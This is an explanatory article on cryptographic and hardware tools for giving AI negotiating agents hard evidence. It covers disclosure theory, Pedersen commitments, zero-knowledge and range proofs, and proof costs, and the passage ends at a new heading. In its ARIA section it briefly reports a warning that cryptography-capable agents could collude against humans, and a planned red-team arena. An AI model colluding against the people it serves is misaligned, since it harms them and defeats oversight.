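# Cryptographic and hardware tools for hard evidence between AI agents

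## Hard evidence in bargaining

In the economics of information, hard evidence is a message that a party can send only if certain facts about that party are true. A bank's signed statement of a balance is hard evidence, but simply saying "we can afford it" is not. The distinction matters for AI agents, which are programs that act for a person or an organisation with little supervision. Developers are building these agents to negotiate, and a program can easily produce any sentence, true or false. Cryptographers and chip designers have built tools that turn some claims into evidence, such as proofs about hidden data, signed credentials, and processors that certify which program they are running. How much these tools help in a negotiation depends on what economists mean by evidence and what goes wrong without it.

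Suppose a printing firm wants to buy a second-hand press from a dealer. Each is a principal, the person or organisation for whom an AI agent negotiates, and their agents settle the price. The firm would pay up to £50,000, and the dealer would accept as little as £44,000 because a third party has bid that much. Neither agent knows the other side's limit, and each has claims it would like to prove.

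- The buyer's agent claims that the firm has £60,000 in its account, that the agent may sign without asking anyone, that another dealer has offered an older press for £43,000, and that the firm will walk away from any price above £46,000.
- The seller's agent claims that the dealer spent £41,000 on buying and repairing the press, that the agent has authority to sell, that a rival bid exists, and that the dealer will not go below £49,000.

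Both stated limits are false. If each agent sticks to its figure, there will be no sale, although any price between £44,000 and £50,000 would suit both principals. The claims about money, authority, costs and rival offers are true, but the agent hearing them cannot tell them from the false ones.

### Types, cheap talk and evidence

A party's type is everything it privately knows that matters to the bargain. The dealer's type includes the condition of the press, what the dealer paid for it, the rival bid and the dealer's reservation price, which is the worst price at which a party would still accept a deal. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, defines the buyer's reservation price with an equation. If the buyer has income *I* and could reach satisfaction *u* by spending the money elsewhere, its reservation price for a good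 of known quality *q* is the price *p* at which buying the good gives it the same satisfaction, so that *U*(*q*, *I* − *p*) = *u*.

Cheap talk is a claim that any type of sender could make without penalty. "We cannot go above £46,000" is cheap talk, since firms with limits of £46,000 and £50,000 can both say it and both have a reason to. Cheap talk can carry information when different types want different things from the listener, but in price bargaining they mostly want the same thing, which is for the dealer to think their limit is low. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, separates evidence from the usual models of communication on this point. Those models rely on differences in what types want, whereas evidence establishes a fact whatever the sender wants.

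Hard evidence is a message that only some types can send, so it rules out the others. Let *T* be the set of all types. A message that only the types in some subset of *T* can send proves that the sender belongs to that subset, so one can write the message as the subset itself. The evidence structure *E*(*t*) lists the messages that type *t* can send. Lipman requires that a type can prove only subsets that contain it, and that if one member of a subset can prove that subset, every member can.

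His example is a pianist, *p*, and someone who cannot play, *n*. *E*(*p*) = {{*p*}, *T*} and *E*(*n*) = {*T*}, where *T* is the message that rules nobody out, equivalent to silence. The pianist can prove her skill by playing, but the other person cannot prove a lack of skill, because a pianist could also choose not to play. The same is true of money. Someone with $20 can show only $10, which proves that she has at least $10 but not that she has no more. This is a problem for the printing firm, which is willing to prove that it can pay £46,000 but is keener to prove that it will not pay more.

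### Unraveling

The effect of hard evidence is easiest to see with a seller who knows the quality of its goods. Suppose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects, and the seller wants the highest price. The seller can prove the exact quality or stay silent, so *E*(*t*) = {{*t*}, *T*}.

Suppose the buyer expects every seller to stay silent. Silence then carries no information, and the buyer pays the average, 2.5. A seller of quality 4 does better by proving its quality and collecting 4. Once the buyer expects that, silence means the quality is 1, 2 or 3, and the price after silence drops to 2. A seller of quality 3 then does better by proving its quality, which lowers the price after silence to 1.5, so a seller of quality 2 does better by proving its quality as well.

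| Qualities still silent | Price after silence | Best seller among them | Its gain from proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rows are steps of reasoning, not events in time. A seller of quality 3 would also prove its quality at the first step, since 3 is more than 2.5, but removing one seller at a time makes the logic easier to follow. Sellers of different quality cannot all stay silent in equilibrium, because the best of them would earn more by proving its quality than by accepting the average. The buyer therefore reads silence as bad news until every type discloses, which economists call unraveling. A seller of quality 1 gets 1 whether or not it sends a proof, because the buyer can infer its quality from its silence.

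The argument still holds when the seller can make vaguer statements, as long as they are true. In Grossman's model, a monopolist sells boxes that can each hold 0 to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. The buyer presumes that an unlabelled box is empty. Because the buyer always assumes the worst quality consistent with what is disclosed, the seller does best by disclosing the exact quality. The buyer needs no past experience with the seller, which makes the result interesting for agents that meet only once.

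Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using a model of a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data about his product. The salesman can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. In one equilibrium, the buyer plans to ignore every report, so the salesman sends only empty ones. Milgrom excludes this equilibrium by requiring the buyer to act in its own interest after every report, even an unexpected one. In every remaining equilibrium, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

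Unraveling depends on three strong assumptions, which the four-quality example illustrates. First, proof must be free. If a proof costs 0.6, sellers of quality 1 and 2 can both stay silent and sell for 1.5, because a quality-2 seller would net only 1.4 after paying for proof. Second, proof must be exact. If the best available certificate reads "at least 3", sellers of quality 3 and 4 both use it and sell for 3.5. Third, every type must have access to proof, and the buyer must know this. If a good seller might lack the document, the buyer cannot infer from silence that a seller is bad, so bad sellers can benefit from staying silent. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, finds across the later literature that unraveling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it has none. Milgrom acknowledged this assumption, noting that his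 buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

For full disclosure to be the only equilibrium, the sender must also gain from every improvement in what the receiver believes. This condition is less often mentioned, and it may not hold in bargaining. Lipman shows how it fails when the receiver can only accept or reject at a fixed price. In the example, the average quality is 2.5, so at a price of 2.2 the buyer accepts without proof. A seller of quality 4 then has no reason to provide any, because the price cannot rise. Full disclosure is still a possible equilibrium, but not the only one. Proving a reservation price can also hurt the sender. A seller that proves high quality gets a better price, but a firm that proves it would pay exactly £50,000 may lead the dealer to charge that much.

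Both 1981 papers also assume that the proofs come from outside the model. Grossman relies on checks after the sale. For example, a jeweller can state a diamond's weight and promise to take the stone back if an objective party finds it lighter. He contrasts this with a promise that the product will make the buyer happy, which no third party can easily verify. Milgrom mentions product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. An agent with no such backing for its claims can offer only cheap talk, and a reservation price, like a buyer's happiness, seems hard for a third party to verify.

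### Why private valuations cost deals

Even if nobody disputed the condition of the press, the two agents could fail to trade because neither knows the other's reservation price. Suppose the dealer would accept as little as £44,000, and its agent thinks the firm's limit is equally likely to be £46,000 or £50,000. If the agent asks for £46,000, the dealer is sure to gain £2,000. If it asks for £50,000, the dealer gains £6,000 half of the time, or £3,000 on average, so the agent asks for £50,000. When the firm's limit is £46,000, the two sides miss a sale that would have benefited both. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that an agent uncertain about its counterpart must weigh a more favourable demand against the risk of refusal, and that the resulting demands are sometimes incompatible.

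A fixed price of £45,000 would have saved the sale in both cases, but only someone who already knew the dealer's limit could have picked it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no procedure, whether a sequence of offers or a neutral mediator, finds the right price whatever the limits are. They consider one buyer, one seller and one object, with two independent valuations that only their owners know. An ideal procedure would make the trade happen whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, without outside money and without either party expecting to lose by taking part. It would also satisfy the incentive constraint, the requirement that no type gains by reporting itself as another type. No procedure does all of this when there is what McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*,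 calls a nontrivial exchange problem, which roughly means real doubt about whether the two should trade at all.

The incentive constraint makes efficient trade impossible without an outside subsidy. A buyer with a high valuation will reveal it only if that leaves the buyer at least as well off as claiming a low one, and the same holds for a seller with a low cost who could claim a high one. If trade is to happen whenever the buyer values the good more than it costs the seller, the gains needed to keep both sides honest add up, on average, to more than the trade is worth, so an outsider would have to cover the difference. A numerical example belongs with the protocols that compute a deal from hidden inputs.

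The theorem assumes that each party's satisfaction is simply the value of the good plus the party's money. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that efficient trade is possible if the parties' utility functions do not respond too strongly to their private information. This matters for a purchase large enough to change how much the buyer cares about its remaining money. For routine commercial haggling, the original assumption seems close enough.

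Hammond and colleagues stress that these failures come from incentives, not a lack of capability, so general progress in AI may not remove them, even if it produces better negotiators. The same reasoning applies to costly conflicts between parties who are unsure of one another's strength or aims.

Hard evidence offers another approach, because the theorem concerns parties who can report their valuations but not prove them. A type that cannot send a certain message cannot imitate a type that can, so the corresponding incentive constraint disappears. The firm with a £50,000 limit wants to pass for one with a £46,000 limit, so the useful message is one that the £46,000 firm can send and the £50,000 firm cannot. A bank statement is not such a message, because the £46,000 firm needs to do the equivalent of proving that it has no more money elsewhere.

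### Negotiators made of software

Another party could in principle check an AI agent's code, inputs and logs, whereas a human negotiator cannot hand over her intentions for inspection. Hammond and colleagues propose giving agents new ways to disclose and verify private information, and they cite the unraveling argument as a reason to expect agents to use them. They suggest that machine-readable code, cryptography and interpretability tools (methods for working out what happens inside a trained model) could make such disclosure easier for AI systems than for people.

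In practice, a company may refuse to show its agent's code to a counterparty. Inspecting the code also would not show whether the limit given to the agent is the company's real one, which is what the dealer cares about most. The company chose its limit before its agent began to negotiate, and it could have given the agent a false one.

Research funders have nevertheless taken up the idea. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from the British public research agency ARIA, describes agents that find counterparties, negotiate and verify claims for their users, and proposes cryptography and secure hardware as the infrastructure for this. ARIA plans to pay for open-source tools and basic research, and to run an "Arena" in which agents compete for prizes while hostile teams try to make them break their security policies. The thesis uses the term "AI Advantage" for dealings that are possible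 between agents but not between people. For example, an agent might read another's code and simulate its behaviour before agreeing to anything. It might also make a strategic commitment, binding itself to a future action in a way that others can check.

The document sets out a plan and reports no results. In it, ARIA warns that agents that know cryptography could collude against humans, and that early versions could leak what they were supposed to protect. Newer kinds of cryptography can prove statements about a computation or compute on encrypted data, but ARIA considers them still impractical for many applications. Secure hardware can already do similar jobs, with weaker security guarantees. The agency would therefore use hardware now where little is at stake, and keep cryptography for high-stakes dealings in which the computation is light or the parties can accept the overhead.

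## Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The printing firm has £60,000 in its account. Its agent wants to prove to the dealer's agent that the balance is at least £50,000 without revealing the exact amount, since a dealer who sees £60,000 may ask for more. This computation is small enough for today's cryptography to handle and needs hash functions, digital signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

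### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, its hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. If the dealer's agent sends the hash of a service record today and the record itself next week, the buyer's agent can recompute the hash to check that nobody has altered the record in between. A bare hash is a poor way to hide a price, because an agent could hash every whole number of pounds up to 100,000 in a moment and look for the match.

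A digital signature relies on a pair of linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The bank uses its private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Changing even one digit of the message makes the check fail. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed the message, but not that the message is true. The dealer must therefore know that the public key belongs to the bank and trust the bank as an issuer, a party whose signature vouches for a fact. A signed bank statement would be sufficient proof, but it would reveal the whole figure.

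### Sealing a number

A cryptographic commitment seals a value so that nobody else can read it until the sender opens it, and the sender cannot change it once it is sealed. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) introduces the idea with a guessing game. Player 1 seals one of two options in an envelope, player 2 names an option, and player 1 then opens the envelope or destroys it. Player 1 wins only by opening it and showing a different option from player 2's. Players who exchange only data can use a commitment in place of the envelope. Two agents could use commitments to swap opening offers, so that neither can adjust its figure after seeing the other's. The cryptography does not force a player to open a commitment, so the rules must deal with refusal, as this game does by counting a destroyed envelope as a loss.

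Range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies between two limits, commonly use the Pedersen commitment. It needs two public numbers, *g* and *h*. To commit to a value *v*, the agent picks a random number *r* and sends

*C* = *g*^*v* · *h*^*r*

To open the commitment, the agent reveals *v* and *r*, and anyone can redo the calculation. The arithmetic takes place in a finite group, where results wrap around instead of growing. A toy version uses *g* = 2 and *h* = 3 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of *g* and *h* then repeat every 11 exponents, so *v* and *r* run from 0 to 10. If *v* = 5 and *r* = 4, 2^5 leaves 9 and 3^4 leaves 12. Their product is 108, which leaves 16 as the commitment.

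A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about *v*. In the toy group, 16 is also the commitment to 6 with *r* = 8, and every other value from 0 to 10 has exactly one *r* that gives 16. Since the agent picked *r* at random, someone who sees 16 learns nothing about *v*, however powerful their computer.

A commitment is binding if the sender cannot open it to a different value. Other openings exist, as the toy group shows, but the sender has to find one. Anyone who finds two openings can work out the exponent *x* for which *g*^*x* = *h* (8 in the toy group). Finding *x* is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows how to solve it on an ordinary computer in real groups, where exponents run to more than 70 digits. The sender must not choose *h*, because it could pick *x* first and compute *h* from it. In *Bulletproofs*, Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017) suggest generating the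 public numbers with a hash function so that nobody knows *x*. They also note that no scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Pedersen's is perfectly hiding, while Halpern and colleagues use one that is perfectly binding but hides the value only from players with limited computing power.

A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate, could do so within minutes for a widely used 256-bit group. Nobody has built such a machine, but Google aims to move to quantum-resistant methods by 2029 (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). The threat to Pedersen commitments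 seems small for a negotiation that ends within hours. Someone with such a machine could later open an old commitment to a false value, but could not discover the true one. Forged bank signatures would be a more serious problem, since many signature schemes also depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard.

Multiplying two Pedersen commitments adds their exponents, so the product commits to the sum of the two hidden values. In the toy group, the commitment to 3 with *r* = 2 is 3. Multiplying it by the earlier commitment, 16, gives 48, which leaves a remainder of 2, the commitment to 8 with *r* = 6. A firm with two bank accounts could use this to prove something about its total funds without disclosing either balance.

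### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In Schnorr's protocol, for example, a prover shows that it knows the secret exponent *x* for which *g*^*x* equals a public number *y*.

1. The prover picks a random number *w* and sends *a* = *g*^*w*.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge *e*.
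3. The prover sends *z* = *w* + *ex*, and the verifier checks that *g*^*z* = *a* · *y*^*e*.

In the toy group, let *x* = 7, so that *y* = 13. If *w* = 3 and *e* = 5, the prover sends *a* = 8 and then *z* = 38, which is the same as 5 because exponents repeat every 11. Both sides of the check equal 9.

The soundness error is the probability that a cheating prover passes. If a prover, having sent *a*, could answer two different challenges *e*₁ and *e*₂ with *z*₁ and *z*₂, it could calculate the secret *x* as (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*e*₁ − *e*₂). A prover that does not know *x* can therefore prepare for only one challenge. It passes with probability 1 in 11 in the toy group and less than 1 in 10^70 in a real one.

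To show that the exchange reveals nothing about *x*, cryptographers describe a simulator, a procedure that produces valid transcripts without the secret. The simulator picks *e* and *z* at random and then computes *a* = *g*^*z* / *y*^*e*. These three numbers pass the check and have the same probability distribution as those from a real exchange. The verifier could have produced such a transcript alone, so it learns nothing about *x* from the exchange. A cheating prover cannot use the simulator, because the simulator chooses *e* before computing *a*, whereas a real prover must send *a* before receiving *e*.

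Agents will usually want to send a proof as a single message. The Fiat–Shamir method allows this by having the prover hash *a* together with the statement and use the result as the challenge. The prover still cannot know the challenge before choosing *a*. Bünz and colleagues warn that a cheating prover can prove false statements if the hash omits the statement. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) also adds a one-time number, the identities of both agents and a reference to the transaction to the hash, so that a proof made for one deal fails if anyone presents it in another.

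### A range proof for the bank balance

Suppose the bank makes a Pedersen commitment to the £60,000 balance and signs it along with the firm's name and the date. It gives the firm's agent the commitment, the signature and the random number *r*. The agent passes on the commitment and signature but keeps the balance and *r* secret.

The dealer's agent checks the signature and divides the commitment by *g*^50,000. The result is a commitment to the balance minus £50,000, which is £10,000, though the dealer's agent cannot see that. The firm's agent must then prove that the hidden difference is not negative. Exponents wrap round, so a balance of £40,000 would give a number more than 70 digits long instead of −10,000. The firm's agent therefore only needs to prove that the difference fits into 16 bits (binary digits), which hold whole numbers up to 65,535.

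In binary, 10,000 is 8,192 + 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 16, so five of the 16 bits are 1. The firm's agent makes a separate commitment to each bit. The dealer's agent raises each commitment to the power of the bit's place value (1, 2, 4 and so on) and multiplies the results. The firm's agent has chosen its random numbers so that the product equals the commitment to the difference. This proves that the sealed digits, multiplied by their place values, add up to the difference, but not that each digit is 0 or 1. A cheat could seal a huge number in one of the places to make the total match a negative difference.

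The agent must therefore prove that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. A commitment to 0 is *h*^*r*, and a commitment to 1 becomes *h*^*r* when divided by *g*, so the agent knows the exponent *r* of one of two numbers, the commitment itself or the commitment divided by *g*. It runs Schnorr's protocol honestly for the number whose exponent it knows and uses the simulator for the other. The two challenges must add up to a single challenge that the agent does not control, so the agent can choose one of them in advance, as the simulator requires, but not both. The verifier sees two valid transcripts and cannot tell which one was simulated.

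Using 16 bits also proves that the balance is below £115,536. With 32 bits, the implied ceiling rises to about £4.3 billion, which reveals nothing useful. Proving that a number is below a limit takes a second range proof. In Gopalakrishna's test case, a trading agent proves that a client's $7.35 million order is within a $10 million cap. It gives one range proof for the cap minus the order and another for the order itself, because a negative order would also be under the cap.

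### What the proofs cost

A separate proof for every bit takes up a lot of space. Bulletproofs, designed by Bünz and colleagues, put all the bits into one commitment. The prover must show that each bit is 0 or 1 and that together they give the right value. Random challenges combine these conditions into one equation about the inner product of two lists (the sum of the products of matching entries). If any condition fails, the combined equation holds with only negligible probability. The prover then repeatedly folds each list into one half as long, sending two group elements each time, until each list contains a single number. Doubling the number of bits adds one fold, which makes the proof 64 bytes longer.

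Gopalakrishna measured both methods on one virtual processor core:

| Bits | Bit-by-bit: size | Time to prove | Time to check | Bulletproofs: size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.1 KB | 191 ms | 194 ms | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.4 ms |
| 16 | 14.1 KB | 362 ms | 376 ms | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 32 | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
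| 64 | 56.5 KB | 1.45 s | 1.50 s | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |

The times exaggerate the mathematical advantage of Bulletproofs, because the bit-by-bit program is in Python and the Bulletproofs program is in Rust, a much faster language. The proof sizes do not depend on the language. A 608-byte proof about a bank balance that takes a few milliseconds would add almost no data or delay to a negotiation between AI agents.

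More complicated statements usually need a SNARK, a short proof that a whole computation ran correctly. Groth16 is a popular SNARK system with very small proofs. In *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026), the Groth16 proof for the bidding phase took 12.9 ms to make and 0.9 ms to check. A proof that the bidder was eligible took under 160 ms, even with more than four billion possible bidders. *ShadowPath* (2026) uses Groth16 to check the status of a credential privately. One version of its proof took 2.1 seconds to make and required sending 484 bytes. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that people in the cryptocurrency business often call short proofs "zero-knowledge" even when they hide nothing, so buyers can't rely on the term alone.

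Groth16 needs a separate setup for each kind of statement, which is a drawback for firms that meet only once. The setup involves secret numbers, and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs, so the two firms must trust somebody else's setup or run one together. An alternative called PLONK uses a single setup for all statements up to a certain size, but in *ShadowPath* it took 25.6 seconds to make a proof, about twelve times as long as Groth16.

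Bulletproofs need no secret setup, but they take longer to check as the statement grows. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports about 1.5 seconds to check a Bulletproof for a fairly simple statement about a location, compared with 220 ms for PLONK. Checking a 32-bit range proof takes less than a thousandth as long as checking the location proof, probably because Bulletproofs suit ranges especially well, though software differences may also contribute. STARK proofs also need no secret setup, and they resist quantum attacks, but they are much larger. In *zk-DEAP* (2026), they averaged about 18 KB, compared with 480 bytes for an 8-bit range Bulletproof.

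The computation needed for a proof also depends on what the bank is willing to sign. If it signs only an ordinary statement, the firm's agent must prove that a hidden document carries a valid signature, which includes proving that it computed the document's hash correctly. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) puts one SHA-256 hash at about 25,000 elementary constraints inside a proof, compared with about 250 for Poseidon, a hash function that suits such proofs. If the bank signs a Pedersen commitment instead, the agent doesn't have to prove the hash computation.

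### Data and the world

Suppose the firm has only £20,000 in the bank, and its agent commits to the number 60,000 without involving the bank. The range proof still works, because the hidden number is at least 50,000. But the proof covers only the number inside the commitment, and in the earlier example only the bank's signature connected that number to an account. Without the signature, a firm with any balance could send the same proof, so it is cheap talk. Gopalakrishna regards this gap between the committed value and the real record, rather than the computation needed to produce the proofs, as the main limit on using them to enforce rules between agents.

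A fact about the world can enter a proof through an issuer's signature, an authenticated data source, a piece of hardware or a public ledger, and each requires some trust. The bank's signature proves what the bank recorded on a certain date, but the firm may have spent the money since. Allen and colleagues point out that a tool for authenticating web data can show which site the data came from, but not whether the site is accurate. Hardware can certify which program made a commitment, but Gopalakrishna notes that this does not establish what data the program received. Some facts, such as the firm's reservation price, may have no obvious source.

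Other claims need no outside source because they are already about data. For their estimate of the quantum threat, Babbush and colleagues designed two quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) for the attack. Babbush and Neven explain that Google wanted others to be able to verify the claim without receiving instructions for an attack, so it published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits. The proof showed that a hidden circuit stayed within stated size limits and gave correct answers on 9,024 test inputs. An agent selling software or data could similarly prove that a file passes the buyer's tests before the buyer pays for it. The checking program still has to be correct, though. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used bugs in Google's original program, which Google has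 since fixed, to get a false claim accepted.

Google could at least write down exactly what the verifier should check, but often nobody can. Suppose the dealer holds confidential letters from engineers that would persuade the firm that the press is reliable. The dealer's agent would like to prove "I have evidence that would convince you if you saw it." A zero-knowledge proof of this needs a program that takes the letters as input and returns yes or no depending on whether they are convincing, and neither side knows how to write one.

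The agents could agree to let a language model judge the letters, and the dealer's agent could then prove that the model's output was yes. This is currently slow. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The dealer could also try different letters in private until one passed, and could write the letters itself unless the proof also covered the engineers' signatures. It would probably be easier to show the letters to an inspector whom both sides trust, or to offer a warranty that costs the dealer money if the press breaks down.

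## What kind of evidence these proofs create

With an ordinary bank statement, the printing firm's agent can reveal the exact balance or reveal nothing. If the bank instead signs a commitment to the balance, the agent can use a range proof to show that the balance is at least £50,000 without revealing the exact figure. The bank vouches for the same fact in both cases, but the agent has different messages to choose from. In economic theory, that difference can change the price, how the gains are split and whether a sale happens.

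### From tools to evidence structures

Let *t* be the balance in the bank's records and *T* the set of all balances a firm might have. The ordinary statement gives *E*(*t*) = {{*t*}, *T*}. This is simple evidence, which lets a party reveal its type exactly or say nothing. Rich evidence lets a party prove any true statement about its type. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2022) uses a version limited to intervals, so a buyer who values a product at 0.5 can prove that its valuation lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Range proofs on a signed commitment provide this kind of evidence about a balance. General-purpose zero-knowledge proofs can also prove statements with gaps, such as "under £20,000 or over £50,000", and any other property that a program can check.

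| What the agent holds | What it can prove | *E*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment that nobody has signed | Nothing about the balance | {*T*} |
| A signed statement | The exact balance | {{*t*}, *T*} |
| A signed certificate of membership in a group *G* | Membership | {*G*, *T*} for members, {*T*} for others |
| A signed commitment, with range proofs | Any range that contains the balance | Every interval containing *t* |
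| A signed commitment, with general zero-knowledge proofs | Any true property that a program can check | Every checkable set containing *t* |

The table describes evidence about one account. Since the firm may have money elsewhere, the same tools can prove only that its total funds are at least some amount *s*. Lipman writes this structure as *E*(*t*) = {[*s*, *t̄*] : *s* ≤ *t*}, where *t* now stands for total funds and *t̄* is the highest possible type.

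Every row includes *T* because the agent can always stay silent. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) treats this freedom as a basic feature of hard evidence. In its example, a person may have found a rare coin on an archaeological expedition. If so, the person can show the coin to a court, but the court cannot search everywhere it might be hidden. A public ledger that displays every balance would remove the freedom to stay silent.

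### Normality

An evidence structure is normal if each type has one message that proves everything its other messages could prove together. Bull and Watson's definition requires type *t* to have a message such that any type able to send it can also send everything else that *t* can send. They note that this is essentially equivalent to the earlier "full reports" condition of the economists Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi, which requires the intersection of all the sets in *E*(*t*) to be in *E*(*t*).

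Lipman's example of a failure is a pianist who can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece. Let *a* be this pianist, *c* someone who plays only classical music and *b* someone who plays only blues. Then *E*(*a*) = {{*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*}, *T*}. Playing both pieces would prove {*a*}, but no single message does.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because an agent can join them with AND. If one proof shows that *t* is in *A* and another shows that it is in *B*, sending both shows that *t* is in their intersection. Bull and Watson note that normality holds whenever a party can freely present any combination of its documents. For instance, the firm's agent could join a bank's proof of funds to a registry's proof of authority to sign. The joined proof must also show that both facts concern the same firm. Otherwise, a firm with money could use another firm's proof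 of authority.

Simple evidence is normal because {*t*} proves everything that can be proved. Joining proofs matters when no single document reveals the whole type. Joining fails if a credential expires after supporting one statement, if the other side accepts only one proof per negotiation, or if a deadline leaves no time for a second slow proof. A single-use credential is not a problem if its one statement can combine several claims.

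When an agent can send only one proof, conventions about which one to send matter. Lipman describes a seller whose product has several features, each good or bad, and who can document only one. If the seller picks a good feature at random, the buyer learns only that at least one is good. If sellers always show the first good feature on an agreed list, a buyer who sees proof about the third feature can also infer that the first two are bad. Agents that can send only a limited number of proofs could therefore convey more information by agreeing on the order in advance.

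Normality also simplifies the design of negotiation protocols. When it holds, one type can pass for another only if it can send the other's most informative message, so a designer can derive the remaining incentive constraints directly from *E*(*t*). Bull and Watson prove that one round of simultaneous reports and evidence is then enough. Without normality, some outcomes need three stages, in which the parties send private messages to a neutral enforcer, the enforcer replies privately, and the parties then show evidence. For example, the pianist could tell a judge that she plays both styles, and the judge could then choose the style of the piece at random. Someone who plays only one style would fail half the time.

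### What partial proofs are worth to a buyer

A buyer negotiating a price may have plenty of evidence but want to reveal little of it. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman use an example to show why coarse proofs help. The buyer's valuation *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A single seller with no costs names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The example assumes that the buyer can prove facts about *v* itself, which a bank statement cannot do.

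Without evidence, a seller who charges *p* makes a sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. The seller's best price is 1/2, which gives the seller 1/4 and the buyer a surplus of 1/8 on average. At that price, half of all possible sales do not happen, although each would benefit both sides.

Simple evidence does not help the buyer. A buyer that reveals *v* pays *v* and gains nothing, so every buyer with a valuation above the price for silence stays silent. If that price were 0.4, the seller would earn more from the silent buyers by charging 0.5 (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) than by charging 0.4 (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). The same reasoning rules out any price for silence below 1/2, so no buyer does better than without evidence. Buyers can do worse in another equilibrium, where the seller assumes that silence means *v* = 1 and every buyer reveals its valuation.

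Now suppose buyers can prove that their valuations lie in a range. Those with valuations above 1/2 prove the range [1/2, 1], the next group proves [1/4, 1/2], and so on, halving each time. When valuations are spread evenly between *a* and *b*, a seller that charges a price *p* in that range earns a profit proportional to *p*(*b* − *p*), which is largest at *p* = *b*/2. This is the lowest valuation in each group, so the seller charges it and everyone buys. The buyer's average surplus rises to 1/6 and the seller's profit to 1/3.

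| Evidence and behaviour | Buyer's average surplus | Seller's profit | Share of sales made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Simple evidence, everyone silent | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Simple evidence, everyone reveals | 0 | 1/2 | All |
| One group certificate, "below 1/2" | 5/32 | 5/16 | 3/4 |
| Range proofs, halving each time | 1/6 | 1/3 | All |

These groups do not unravel, because the buyers with the lowest valuations in each group gain nothing by leaving. A buyer with a valuation of 0.5 pays 0.5 in the top group and would pay the same after revealing its valuation. A buyer at 0.6 might try to prove a narrower range, such as 0.5 to 0.65, but the seller can respond to an unexpected proof by assuming the highest valuation in that range and charging 0.65.

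In equilibria where buyers prove that their value lies in an interval, their average surplus is at most 1/6. If the top group runs from λ to 1, each buyer in it pays λ, and λ must be at least 1/2 because otherwise the seller would charge more. The remaining buyers face the same problem on a smaller scale, so the average price is λ/(1 + λ). This is lowest at λ = 1/2, where it equals 1/3.

A single certificate for valuations below 1/2 achieves three-quarters of the improvement for both the buyer and the seller. The seller charges certificate holders 1/4 and everyone else 1/2. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman prove more generally that both sides can gain if some low-value buyers have a certificate that no high-value buyer can obtain. They compare such a certificate to a student or senior discount. An issuer can provide one with an ordinary signature and no zero-knowledge proof.

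A small cost of disclosure can destroy these gains if the seller can change prices in tiny steps. Suppose valuations run up to £1,000, so that buyers in the second group prove that their valuations are between £250 and £500 and pay £250. If each proof costs a penny, a buyer with a valuation of £250.005 prefers to stay silent. The seller can then charge the remaining members slightly more, which drives out more of them, and in the only equilibrium, nobody discloses. But if the seller charges whole pounds, raising the price from £250 to £251 is profitable only when a proof costs buyers more than 0.4 pence. A few milliseconds of computing costs far less, though a buyer that also dislikes losing privacy could still stay silent.

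### How many outcomes rich evidence allows

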